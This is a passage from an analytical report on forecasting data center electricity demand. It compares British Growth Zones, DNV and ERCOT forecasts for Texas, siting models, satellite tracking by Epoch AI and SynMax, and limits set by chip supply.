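The British government began naming AI Growth Zones in 2025, offering data centers help with planning and power. Electric Insights' *AI and data centres push up Britain's electricity demand* describes the first five as areas with good grid connections, steady low-carbon generation and nearby cities. The government has also promised electricity discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and £14 in the North East of England, starting in April 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary law.

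There is little evidence that the zones have changed where projects apply. The *NGED DFES 2025 technology change logs*, a planning document from National Grid, which runs local networks, credits the zones with a fast-growing pipeline of large projects around the country. NESO told Parliament only that the zones "could" shift locations. Its survey found clusters of proposed demand in Scotland and the Midlands as well as the South East, whereas most existing data centers are around London.

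But the survey also covers other kinds of demand, and the queue had already reached 125 gigawatts by June 2025, before the government named most of the zones. Developers may also have chosen the sites first, as EuropeanPowell (2026) suggests in *Zoned by the Applicants*, which argues that "the map was drawn before the zone." If so, a zone is a sign that a project already exists and has official support, which might still improve its chances of opening on time.

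A fair test would compare the change in applications after each zone was named with the change in similar areas that had no zone. It would need the date and location of every application and would have to exclude projects that developers had proposed before the announcement. Even strong incentives may have a limited effect, since NESO expects Scotland to attract at most 20% of future data center demand.

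### What carries over from the United States

Britain, like America, has a large gap between requests and operating data centers, and British developers hold spare sites for much the same reasons as Texan ones. But Britain has one national count, so a forecaster doesn't have to reconcile dozens of utilities' methods. NESO can also require information from every project in the transmission queue, which should make duplicates within the country easier to find, though copies of the same project in France or Norway would remain hidden.

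Ireland is further strong evidence for basing forecasts on signed agreements, which predicted growth there even when the regulator had almost closed the grid to new applicants. But the British contracts show that agreements are a reliable guide only if they cost something.

Some signals that forecasters can use in the United States have no close equivalent in Ireland or Great Britain. Britain has a single wholesale electricity price, and Ireland shares one with Northern Ireland, so a forecaster can't compare wholesale prices in Dublin and Cork, or in London and Glasgow, as one can in Virginia and Texas. British regions also don't compete by offering their own sales tax exemptions, as American states do. The use of on-site power may be more similar to that in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Race for Power* reports roughly 117 active cases and enquiries for connecting British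 data centers to the gas network. Some of these data centers could open without appearing as large new loads on the grid.

The American finding about price needs the most care in Europe, where the price gaps are big enough to matter to whoever pays the electricity bills. Electricity for a gigawatt campus running all year would cost about £1.4 billion more at the British price than at the French one, or roughly $1.8 billion at $1.30 to the pound. That is ten times the saving in the earlier American example, and over five years it would make up for about two years of delay. The largest buyers may negotiate better rates than these averages, which would narrow the gap. Anthony at GridteamAI considers high electricity bills the best single explanation for how little of the British queue has been built. They don't explain why so many projects are waiting for connections, but the developers who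 plan to sell their sites will never pay those bills.

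## A forecast for Texas that combined several signals

Most of the forecasts described so far start from one kind of evidence, such as utility requests or a broker's records. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the consultancy DNV worked with ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, on a ten-year forecast that combined several kinds. Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues explain the method in *Predicting the Unpredictable*. Two of the four authors work for ERCOT, so the paper isn't an outside review of the operator's forecasting.

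DNV counted individual projects to forecast capacity through 2027. For the years to 2035, it estimated how much of the country's growth Texas would attract. It then used electricity meter readings to convert data center capacity into demand on the grid.

### Checking projects against permits and satellite images

DNV's main source was a commercial database from Baxtel, a company that tracks data centers. The database lists the address, size, type and stage of development of about 3,700 American sites. DNV also had ERCOT's log of 244 grid requests from data center developers. Developers said that planning and permits usually took four to six years in the ERCOT region, and construction another 1.5 to 2.5 years. Any project due to open by 2027 should therefore already have been in the database or the log.

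The consultants checked 41 of the 407 Texas sites in the database and 40 of the 244 requests. They used news reports, permits, regulatory records, satellite images and interviews with developers to judge how likely each project was to be finished, how big it would be and when it would start computing. The sample covered 55% of the planned megawatts, so it must have favored large projects.

DNV then applied what it had learned to the other sites in the database, but not to the other 204 grid requests, because it judged that the 40 it had checked included most of the viable ones. This is very different from counting a fixed percentage of every request.

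| Installed capacity in gigawatts | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | 10.2 | 13.7 | 19.4 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Base case | 10.2 | 14.7 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 44.8 |
| High case | 10.2 | 30.7 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

The base case uses DNV's best estimate of each opening date. The high case brings projects forward by a year where possible, while the low case delays them by one or two years and allows for some cancellations. The totals include cryptocurrency mines.

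Moving the opening dates by a year more than doubles the 2026 forecast, from 14.7 to 30.7 gigawatts. But the low and base cases for 2030 differ by only 25 megawatts, so DNV was almost certain how much capacity developers would finish by then, though unsure when they would build it.

That confidence is hard to justify, because the base case requires developers to complete nearly everything they had announced, and the earlier cases from Texas and Ohio suggest they won't. The base case adds 34.6 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030, but Baxtel listed only 29.3 gigawatts as planned or under construction in Texas in July 2025. The rest presumably comes from grid requests.

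### Dividing national growth among counties

After 2027, many new data centers will come from projects that nobody had announced in 2025. To allow for them, DNV estimated each county's share of national growth:

New capacity in a county = national growth that year × the county's share

The national growth rates came from published forecasts by organizations such as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the International Energy Agency and BloombergNEF. DNV estimated the shares with a regression, using changes in each county's capacity between Baxtel's August 2024 and July 2025 databases. Five characteristics of a county had significant effects:

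- its share of the US population;
- the price of electricity for industrial customers;
- the data center capacity already installed;
- the capacity planned or under construction;
- the presence of long-haul fiber-optic cables.

DNV fitted separate models for cloud companies' own data centers, rented space and cryptocurrency mines, and for counties with and without existing capacity. The forecast is calculated one year at a time, so data centers added to a county in 2028 count as existing capacity and change its predicted share for 2029. The regional forecast is the sum of the forecasts for Texas counties on the ERCOT grid.

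Tax credits, labor costs and weather had no significant effect. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is because existing data centers already reflect those influences. For example, if a tax break attracted data centers to a county, they would already be counted in the county's existing capacity. This is plausible, and it may help explain why other studies disagree about taxes. But it also means the model can't predict the effect of a new policy. If a state introduced a tax break next year, the forecast wouldn't change until developers had announced or opened projects there.

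The model only weakly supports using electricity prices in forecasts. The paper doesn't publish the coefficients, so readers can't tell how much price mattered or whether higher prices attracted or discouraged growth. Its summary of the significant variables doesn't include price. The model doesn't include land prices.

### Rapid growth, then a plateau

The long-term base forecast is 42 gigawatts in 2030 and 48 in 2035. Texas would therefore add about 26 gigawatts in the two years to 2027, but only 12 in the eight years after that.

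Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the slowdown to other regions gaining share, and Baxtel's figures support this explanation. The ERCOT region accounted for 24% of the national growth in finished capacity in the year to July 2025, but only about 18% of the growth in projects planned or under construction. The central states, the Midwest and the Southeast increased their shares.

Part of the slowdown may also come from the way DNV joined the two forecasts, because switching from a generous count of projects to a cautious national total flattens the forecast even if developers don't slow down. The published national forecasts average between 5% and 15% growth a year over the decade. Baxtel's figures imply that the country had about 44 gigawatts in mid-2025. From that base, the Texas additions alone would require national capacity to grow by more than 20% a year until 2027. The published forecasts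 may assume faster growth in the early years, but Texas would still have to take an implausibly large part of it.

The two parts also give inconsistent totals for 2030. The count of known projects reaches 44.8 gigawatts, but the long-term model reaches only 42, even though it is supposed to include projects that developers hadn't yet proposed.

DNV took its national totals from other sources, so its model can't be used to check them. The model is more useful for predicting how growth will be split between regions.

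### Why ERCOT expected more

In April 2025, ERCOT forecast that data centers would reach 37.9 gigawatts in 2030, according to the text of the DNV paper. However, the paper's summary table lists that figure beside the forecasts for 2027, where it looks close to DNV's 35.8 gigawatts.

The correct year is almost certainly 2030. The text gives 37.9 gigawatts as 27% of the peak demand ERCOT expected for that year, which matches the adjusted 2030 forecast of 138 gigawatts that Utility Dive reported. It would be 37% of the 103.7 gigawatts ERCOT expected for summer 2027, and 26% of the 145 gigawatts GovTech reported for 2031.

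The table also compares different quantities. ERCOT's 37.9 gigawatts is the peak power it expected data centers to draw, while DNV's 35.8 is the most that finished data centers could use. DNV's meter readings suggest that data centers peak at 40% to 50% of their approved connection. At that rate, the 42 gigawatts of capacity that DNV forecasts for 2030 would draw 17 to 21 gigawatts at peak, about half of ERCOT's forecast.

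ERCOT had also counted data centers at about half their requested power, so most of the gap between the forecasts must come from which projects each one included. ERCOT started with the utilities' lists, which included many large projects due between 2027 and 2032. Most of these projects had no identifying information that DNV could have checked. ERCOT then reduced the listed demand using the success rates of projects due between 2022 and 2024. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that these rates are too high for projects with later dates, which have more time to run into trouble.

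The utilities' lists had also grown because more utilities were reporting. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) shows that 17 utilities answered ERCOT's 2025 survey, up from 7 the year before. Over the same period, expected data center growth by 2030 rose from 29.6 to 78 gigawatts. Some of that increase may be demand that the ten additional utilities already knew about in 2024.

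### What 54 electricity meters recorded

ERCOT gave DNV meter readings from 54 data centers and cryptocurrency mines, covering one to almost six years of operation. The consultants first measured how long each site took to start computing after it began drawing power.

| Type of site | Sites | Median wait in days | Wait at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mine | 13 | 42 | 305 |
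| Large AI data center | 6 | 0 | 800 |
| Large cloud data center | 28 | 88 | 1,042 |
| Rented space | 7 | 0 | 92 |

Many sites started almost immediately after being energized, but a quarter of the large cloud data centers took at least 446 days. The figures imply that four of the six AI sites had no wait and the other two took 686 and 800 days. An energized site can therefore go two years without much computing, although six sites are too few to estimate how often this happens.

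DNV then compared the power each site used with the size of the connection the utility or ERCOT had approved. Among sites with at least four and a half years of readings, each site's highest draw to date rose for the first year or two, then leveled off at an average of 40% to 50% of the approved connection. The daily peak was lower, averaging about 20% of the connection for nearly three years and rising to about 30% after five and a half years.

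These figures may be a poor guide to new AI campuses. The readings end in August 2025, so a site with four and a half years of readings was already running by early 2021, before the AI boom. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) reports a similar figure, 49.8%, for newer data centers. That is somewhat reassuring, though few of those data centers were likely to be large AI sites.

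Cryptocurrency mines also use power more flexibly than AI data centers. ERCOT assumes that large flexible customers, mostly mines, halve their use in the hours of highest summer demand and cut it to 15% when the gap between demand and wind and solar output is largest. DNV puts mines at 51% of peak data center demand in 2025 and forecasts that their share will fall to 23% by 2035. AI tenants who want constant power will replace some of that flexible demand.

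An AI campus might use much more of its grid connection. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (Kim, Dong and Xie, 2026) assumes a steady 80% use in its model of Texas. At that rate, DNV's 42 gigawatts would draw about 34 gigawatts in 2030, close to ERCOT's 37.9. The two forecasts could therefore be similar on demand even though they differ on how many data centers developers will build.

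Another problem with the conversion is that DNV measured use as a share of the approved connection but multiplied that share by installed capacity. Suppose a campus with a 500-megawatt connection has finished only one of two identical 250-megawatt buildings, and that building peaks at 200 megawatts. The campus is using 40% of its connection but 80% of its installed capacity. Multiplying the installed 250 megawatts by 40% would predict a peak of only 100 megawatts. If many of the metered sites were partly built, DNV's forecast of demand is too low.

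### From 500 requested megawatts to load on the grid

Suppose a developer asks a Texas utility for 500 megawatts for a data center and has no contract, but a utility officer vouches for the project. With ERCOT's two discounts from 2025, the expected peak demand is:

500 megawatts × 55.4% × 49.8% = 138 megawatts

Haesler (2025), in *2025 RTP Load Update*, gives the same calculation for a 100-megawatt request, which counts as 27.6 megawatts. The result is an average across many projects, and this data center will probably use either much more than 138 megawatts or nothing at all.

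DNV would instead investigate whether the data center was likely to open. If it was, the base case would count all 500 megawatts as installed capacity from the expected opening date. Based on the older sites, DNV would expect the data center's power demand to peak at 200 to 250 megawatts after about two years. Its daily peaks would average around 100 megawatts at first and 150 later.

ERCOT itself would count the data center differently depending on what the forecast was for.

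| Purpose of ERCOT's 2025 forecast | With a signed contract | With an officer's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether Texas has enough power plants | 249 megawatts | 138 megawatts |
| Planning transmission lines | 500 megawatts | 138 megawatts |
| Estimating ERCOT's fee income | 249 megawatts | 50 megawatts |

ERCOT charges a fee on electricity use to pay for its operations. Vegas and colleagues explain that ERCOT wanted a conservative estimate of that income, so it cut the energy expected from officer-letter projects to 20% and delayed all large projects by a year. The 50 megawatts in the table is based on the assumption that the usual cut for data centers also applies. These choices make sense because ERCOT could run short of money if it overestimated demand. When it plans transmission, underestimating demand could leave it with too few lines. A forecaster who uses one of these numbers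 therefore needs to know whether ERCOT was trying to avoid an overestimate or an underestimate.

ERCOT's April forecast may also have counted project delays twice. In calculating the 55.4% success rate, a project due in December 2024 counted as a failure if it wasn't running by February 2025, although recent projects had opened about 220 days late on average. ERCOT then delayed the remaining demand by another 180 days. It dropped the extra delay when it adapted the forecast for transmission planning in June.

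### How the 2026 forecast is doing

DNV forecast 14.7 gigawatts for 2026, which the latest counts don't directly measure. ERCOT counted 5.9 gigawatts in operation in April, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. That count adds up each site's highest power use to date, so it needs to be compared with a forecast of peak use.

14.7 gigawatts × 40% to 50% = 5.9 to 7.3 gigawatts

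The forecast looks reasonable because the April count had already reached the bottom of the forecast range. But ERCOT counts a different set of sites, so the match could be a coincidence.

The base forecast of 35.8 gigawatts by the end of 2027 looks much too high. It requires another 21 gigawatts of installed capacity in one year, but the ERCOT region added only 3.2 gigawatts in the year to July 2025. By July 2026, ERCOT had approved only 9.5 gigawatts of large loads to energize. Older data centers and campuses with their own power plants would add to that, but probably not enough to reach the forecast.

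The grid would also need more power plants. At 40% to 50% use, the extra 21 gigawatts would add 8 to 11 gigawatts of peak demand in a year. Vegas and colleagues point to the early 2000s as a period of unusually fast construction in Texas, when companies built just over 27 gigawatts of gas plants in five years.

DNV finished its forecast before the governor's pause in August. Patel reported an estimate that the pause could delay more data center load than DNV expected Texas to have in 2027. Many of the affected projects weren't due until after 2027, but the pause makes DNV's low case of 19.4 gigawatts more believable than its base case.

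### One unusual year of data

DNV had comparable Baxtel databases for only two dates, so it fitted its regression to a single year of change. In that extraordinary year, planned and unfinished capacity grew by 168% nationwide, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, who acknowledge that data from other years might have produced very different results. One year of data isn't enough to distinguish a county's lasting appeal from a temporary rush. If several developers happened to choose the same county in 2025, the model may forecast more growth there as a result.

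Duplicate listings could distort the regional shares because DNV checked many of the Texas projects but couldn't do the same for the rest of the country. If a company announced one project in three states, DNV could have removed the Texas copy and left the other two. The model would then underestimate Texas's share of growth, whereas Texas forecasts usually count too many projects there.

The paper doesn't report a test on data that the model hadn't used, but a researcher could now run one by entering the July 2025 figures, predicting each county's share of the next year's growth, and comparing the results with Baxtel's 2026 database. A useful benchmark would be a rule that gives each county the same share of growth as its share of existing capacity. If the regression can't beat that rule, the population, fiber and price data add little to the forecast.

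### Maps of where data centers could go

Other researchers have mapped where a data center could operate, which is easier to establish than where a company will build one. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assesses 22 sites using five categories: energy supply, the energy system, supporting infrastructure, the environment, and governance and community concerns. Seventeen of the sites belong to the US Department of Energy, two are private data center sites, and three are retired power plants.

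Most sites showed moderate potential. The highest-ranked were Stargate and the Pantex nuclear weapons plant, both in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. Stargate's rank is weak evidence that the framework can predict companies' choices, because construction there began long before RAND published its report. The other two are federal sites, so whether they get data centers depends partly on government decisions. RAND's categories are more useful for comparing sites already under consideration than for finding new ones.

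In *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data*, Janosov (2026) divides the contiguous United States into 4,348 hexagons, identifies 40 that already have large data centers, and looks for others with similar power infrastructure and environmental conditions. Each hexagon gets the lower of its power and environmental scores, so a cool climate can't make up for a lack of transmission lines.

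To estimate capacity, Janosov multiplies the suitable area by the power density of existing large data centers and adds the capacity already there. Two versions of the method give national ranges of 24 to 78 gigawatts and 26 to 106 gigawatts. Janosov describes these figures as limits under present conditions and warns against reading them as forecasts.

Even as limits, the study's figures are probably too low. The study starts from only 4.5 to 5 gigawatts of existing demand at large data centers, which it calls a conservative minimum. Its power densities also come from existing sites, but new AI campuses can fit a gigawatt into one location. The method looks for places like those developers have already chosen, so it will tend to miss sites that become attractive for new reasons, such as a gas supply for on-site generation. The hexagons are large, at about 1,800 square kilometers each if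 they cover the country, so a suitable one may contain very few usable sites.

Kim and colleagues look more closely at whether a grid could serve a large campus. They place a data center at each connection point on an artificial Texas grid with 2,000 points, then test whether the grid still works when a single line or generator fails. A location passes if the grid still works in at least 95% of these cases. They then simulate the electricity market and discard locations where the market can't operate.

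| How the data center uses power | Locations for 1 gigawatt | Locations for 2 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily | 193 | 57 |
| With a cut at peak hours | 226 | 68 |
| With some use moved to other hours | 210 | 69 |

Doubling the size of the data center eliminates about 70% of the locations, and the largest projects fit mainly near major transmission lines and power plants. A forecaster could use this to narrow the search for gigawatt campuses. Flexible power use adds some locations but matters much less than size.

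The grid is artificial because the details of the real one are confidential, so the map doesn't identify actual sites. But Kim and colleagues propose that grid planners publish a list of approved locations and offer connections there in 12 to 18 months, compared with five to eight years for projects that need major grid upgrades. Developers would then have a strong reason to choose from the list, which would make the map a much better forecast.

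### Maps of where data centers should go

*Optimal County-Level Siting of Data Centers in the United States* (Vabson, Za'ter and colleagues, 2026) searches 3,066 counties to find the cheapest combination of location and power supply for building and running a 200-megawatt data center for 20 years. The total cost includes transmission lines, substations, fiber, water, grid electricity and on-site generation, plus penalties for using scarce water. In the base case, which allows solar, wind, geothermal and small nuclear reactors, the cheapest solution relies mainly on solar and the grid.

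The total doesn't include the revenue a company loses while it waits for power, which can outweigh years of savings on electricity. A developer could therefore have good reason to reject the model's cheapest county. The 1.2% discount rate also gives future savings more weight than most companies would, which favors solar panels and other equipment that is expensive to build but cheap to run.

Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, do account for connection delays. They estimate that 10% to 15% of the world's data centers will still be waiting for a connection in 2030. They model moving new capacity to places with available energy, water, land and fiber, and sending computing work there over the internet. This could bring more than 95% of the delayed capacity into operation, with Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula as the preferred locations.

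These results describe what a global planner might do. Individual companies may prefer to expand near data centers they already run, as Amazon and others did around Dublin despite high electricity prices. The study is therefore better evidence of where companies could build if the wait for power became too long than of where they will build by 2030.

### A forecast from company documents

In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to predict where companies would build. They used language models to analyze corporate reports, policy documents and news coverage from 2015 to 2025, and estimated how likely AI data centers were at particular locations and why each company might choose them. They associated Microsoft and Oracle with regulation and tax incentives, Google and Meta with renewable energy and good internet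 connections, and Amazon with customer demand and existing infrastructure.

Accounting for differences between companies could improve a forecast. DNV's regression applies the same formula to every large cloud company, but a model that distinguishes Google from Oracle might predict that they would build the same amount of new capacity in different places. However, public documents give the reasons companies choose to share, and a company may be more willing to mention renewable energy than a tax break.

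Chen and colleagues forecast electricity use by combining the AI workloads of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple with assumed expansion rates of 15%, 25% and 35%. The six companies' total use rises from 118 terawatt-hours in 2024 to between 239 and 295 in 2030. The forecast omits xAI and the former bitcoin miners, so it would miss some of the largest new AI sites unless one of the six companies rented them.

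The forecast for Ireland looks particularly doubtful. In the middle scenario, these companies use more than 15 terawatt-hours there in 2030. That is about twice what all of Ireland's data centers used in 2025, and more than the country's grid operator expects even in 2034. Ireland has many of the features that companies praise in their documents, but few data centers there could get a new grid connection after 2021.

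## National lists of planned sites, checked against construction and chip supply

A forecast for every state needs a national list of planned sites. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) uses one from Aterio, a company that collects projects from press releases, permits, utility filings, investor presentations and satellite images. The paper drops sites with no opening date, which leaves 5,105 existing and planned campuses, based on announcements up to March 2026.

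### 430 gigawatts of announcements

If developers finished everything on the list on time, American data centers would have 430 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2030. The same data imply about 39 gigawatts in 2025, so developers would have to add an average of 78 gigawatts a year. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a review by a firm that monitors construction by satellite, estimates that developers added about 11 gigawatts in 2025.

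Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues calculate that these data centers would use 2,086 terawatt-hours in 2030. They call this an outer bound because developers won't build everything, though they add that companies could still announce more sites for the same years. McKinsey projects 606 terawatt-hours for 2030, and Berkeley Lab projects 325 to 580 for 2028.

The list describes the present much better than the future. If data centers run at 67% of capacity on average, the list implies that they used 230 terawatt-hours in 2025, close to a separate estimate of 250 terawatt-hours.

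About half the campuses had no power figure. The researchers gave each of these the average for its state and opening year, or the national average for that year if the state had no figures. Suppose a state has ten campuses planned for 2029 and only one has a published size, 2,000 megawatts. This method would count all ten at that size, for a total of 20 gigawatts. If developers mostly publicize the size of their biggest projects, the method will overstate the national total and rank states with one or two giant projects too high.

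### Do announced sites show where the built ones will be?

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues argue that the locations of announced data centers are informative about where companies eventually build. This assumption is fairly safe for their purpose. They wanted to know whether data centers were moving to places with dirtier electricity, which depends only on how capacity is split among 13 large regions. They found that changes in location explain about 3% of the projected growth in carbon emissions from 2024 to 2030. A project that moved from Dallas to Abilene wouldn't affect that result, but it would make a forecast for either city wrong.

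A forecast by state also depends on how much of its announced capacity each state completes:

State's share of what is built = its share of announcements × (its completion rate ÷ the national completion rate)

Suppose a state has 30% of the capacity announced nationally. If developers complete 10% of the announced capacity in that state and 20% elsewhere, the state will get only about 18% of the capacity built.

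Completion rates could easily differ this much. Some of the tentative projects that Texas utilities had to report may have reached commercial lists. Where land with a grid connection is expensive, more people will propose sites they never intend to build on. Duplicate announcements in different states would also distort the shares.

Some announcements give only a combined capacity for several sites. OpenAI said its sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could reach a total of 1.5 gigawatts, but Epoch AI expects no more than 0.3 gigawatts at Lordstown, which has since banned future data centers. A list that split the total evenly would assign Lordstown more than twice the capacity it is likely to get.

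Two other datasets help test the ranking. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, used satellite images to check 403 large data centers that were operating between May 2024 and April 2025. Epoch AI tracks newer AI sites, including ones still under construction.

| State | Rank by capacity on Aterio's list for 2030 | Large data centers operating in 2024–25 | AI sites tracked in late 2026 |
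|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 22 | 15 |
| Virginia | 2 | 142 | 7 |
| Ohio | 4 | 38 | 7 |
| Iowa | Below 10 | 26 | 4 |
| Oregon | Below 10 | 56 | 4 or fewer |

Texas has by far the most AI sites that have reached construction, so its lead on the list isn't just a result of plans being easy to file. Its ranking would look much too high if the list were compared only with older data centers. Virginia's 142 data centers are mostly single buildings of modest size, whereas many of the newer sites are whole campuses.

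Some evidence also suggests that the shift to rural areas on Aterio's list is real. Data centers that opened from 2010 to 2023 were in neighborhoods averaging 1,534 people per square kilometer, compared with 383 for those planned for 2026 to 2030. The average had already fallen to 610 for sites with opening dates in 2024 and 2025.

Georgia, Pennsylvania and Utah will be a harder test of the announcements. They rank third, fifth and sixth on the list, but none is among the four states where Guidi and colleagues found that data centers use the most electricity, or the five where Epoch AI tracks the most sites. If large campuses open there by 2030, the announcements will have provided information that the locations of existing data centers didn't.

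### Measuring what exists

Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and it judges that the developer has a good chance of finishing, so most of its forecasts cover only the next two or three years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the database covered 86 sites in September 2026. By the end of November it covered 99, with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead.

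For many sites, the power estimate starts with a count of cooling units:

Power for computing = capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the cooling units also remove heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products.

At one Google building in Omaha, satellite images showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the same building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which allows an independent check. Cooling towers usually need 3 gallons per minute for each ton of cooling, and a ton removes about 4.4 kilowatts of heat:

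144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kilowatts = 212 megawatts

Other checks were less exact. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. The model is probably less accurate than these results suggest, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using some of the same data. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, which would make it hard for an outsider to repeat the work.

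An accurate estimate of a site's power can still overstate its AI computing capacity if some of that power goes to other computing. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 it removed five buildings and a tent from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, on the advice of an industry expert. The expert said the tent was not for AI and the buildings did not hold the AI chips Epoch AI had assigned to them. The removal cut the site's expected final size from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1 million.

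### Five forecasts and what happened

In November 2025, Epoch AI named five American sites that would probably reach a gigawatt of total power capacity in 2026, a forecast that can be compared with its later records.

| Site | Month forecast for 1 gigawatt | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | January | Reached by October at the latest |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI) | February | Reached in June |
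| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March, borderline | About 760 megawatts from June |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May | About 810 megawatts in late November |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | July | Reached in November |

The later record counts only computing equipment, so the table adds Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling. All five sites opened in the forecast locations, as expected, since they were already under construction. The forecast dates were less accurate. Colossus 2 and Abilene were each about four months late, a large error for forecasts made only three and eight months ahead.

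Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the Fayetteville site at 636 megawatts of computing equipment once the last two planned buildings opened in June, so the site was late and smaller than expected. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* gives the third quarter of 2028 as the expected completion date for the Ohio site. Some of the Ohio site's shortfall comes from the buildings that Epoch AI removed, not from slow construction. By late November, however, Colossus 2 had passed the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had predicted for 2026.

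Larger plans have been delayed too. The 2025 forecast was that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would be fully operational by September 2027. Epoch AI now expects this in the second quarter of 2028.

The "actual" dates are also estimates. Epoch AI uses the earliest date at which it expects a site to have reached each milestone, so the true delays may be longer than the recorded ones.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows how much judgment goes into one date. According to a regulatory filing, building 4 was due by March 24, 2026. It looked complete from above that day, but fewer cars were parked outside than at the two working buildings. Epoch AI first dated the building's opening to April 1, then changed the date to late May after Oracle wrote on April 22 that 200 megawatts were operational. It got the November date in the table for the last two buildings by assuming that building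 8 would take as long to finish as building 3 had from a similar stage.

Heat is more direct evidence that a data center is running. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* describes using a drone with a thermal camera to confirm that Abilene's first two buildings were running. They had opened 12 months after vertical construction began, faster than any others in the records behind Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Despite that fast start, the campus as a whole did not keep to its schedule.

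### SynMax's predictions for Texas

SynMax's *ERCOT 2026 Vulcan Summer Analysis* used satellite images from January 2026 to predict which Texas projects would open by August. Developers had planned 4.7 gigawatts, about half of it for cryptocurrency mining. SynMax thought 3.1 gigawatts would probably be late because construction hadn't progressed far enough, which left 1.6 gigawatts.

ERCOT's records fit the lower number, 1.6 gigawatts, better than the higher one, 4.7. If new sites peak at 40% to 50% of their approved connections, as older ones do, 1.6 gigawatts would add 0.6 to 0.8 gigawatts of demand and 4.7 would add 1.9 to 2.4. Demand from ERCOT's large customers rose by about half a gigawatt between March and July. This is only a rough test, because it leaves out the first two months of the year and new data centers may take a year or more to reach their peak.

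SynMax also predicted when the first building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Shackelford County would open. It was due to open on June 30, 2026, but in mid-January it was only a foundation. SynMax said the building would very likely miss that date and gave September 30, 2027, as its median estimate.

The first part was right. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* reported no working capacity on July 8 and estimated that the building would open in August 2027, six weeks before SynMax's median date. But it was easy to predict that a bare foundation wouldn't become a working data center in less than six months. The more useful result is that SynMax's estimate of a delay of more than a year agrees with one Epoch AI later made from a state construction filing.

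### How much of 2026's capacity was late

In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline Climate had found no sign of construction on up to 11 gigawatts of data center capacity due in 2026. In July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) gave the same number from another research firm, Currence, out of 16 gigawatts due that year. The two findings are so alike that they may rest on the same data, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as independent.

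Currence expected 30% to 50% of the year's capacity to be late, but by its own figures the share would probably be higher. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so if 11 of the 16 gigawatts really hadn't been started by July, at least 69% of the capacity would not be finished that year.

SynMax's list was much longer, with nearly 600 projects and more than 30 gigawatts that developers had claimed would open in 2026. By April, SynMax thought about 200 projects, with about 10 gigawatts, were likely to open that year. Those 10 gigawatts would be about a third of the capacity on SynMax's list but more than 60% of the capacity on Currence's, which leaves out sites of 50 megawatts or less. Forecasters therefore can't safely apply a realization rate from one list to another.

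SynMax also found that projects due in 2025 took five months less to build than its older records would suggest. That finding is consistent with widespread delays because it covers only projects that broke ground. A forecaster could count far fewer of the unstarted projects while expecting those under construction to be finished faster than earlier projects were.

The Financial Times used SynMax's data to report that projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their deadlines by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied this, but Abilene's later buildings suggest that SynMax was at least partly right.

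Delays can also disappear from a list when its completion dates are revised. Currence found that more than a quarter of the capacity due in 2025 missed its completion date, and that developers had quietly postponed another 10%. SynMax measures delay against the date a company has committed to, which works only if someone has kept the original date. A forecaster who wants to score a list later should therefore save a copy now.

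### The limit set by chips

An AI data center without chips does no computing, so chip production limits how much AI capacity the world can use. The first attempt to apply that limit to American utility forecasts was probably too strict. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, made the calculation in four steps:

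1. It added up data center forecasts from regions with 77% of the country's generating capacity, using the low case where there was one. Demand grew by 57 gigawatts from 2025 to 2030.
2. It estimated that each AI chip needed about 1.5 kilowatts in 2025 and 1.75 in 2030, including its share of servers and cooling.
3. Dividing the growth by the power per chip gave an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.
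4. It started from the 3.85 million AI chips shipped in 2023 and assumed production would grow by an average of 10.7% a year.

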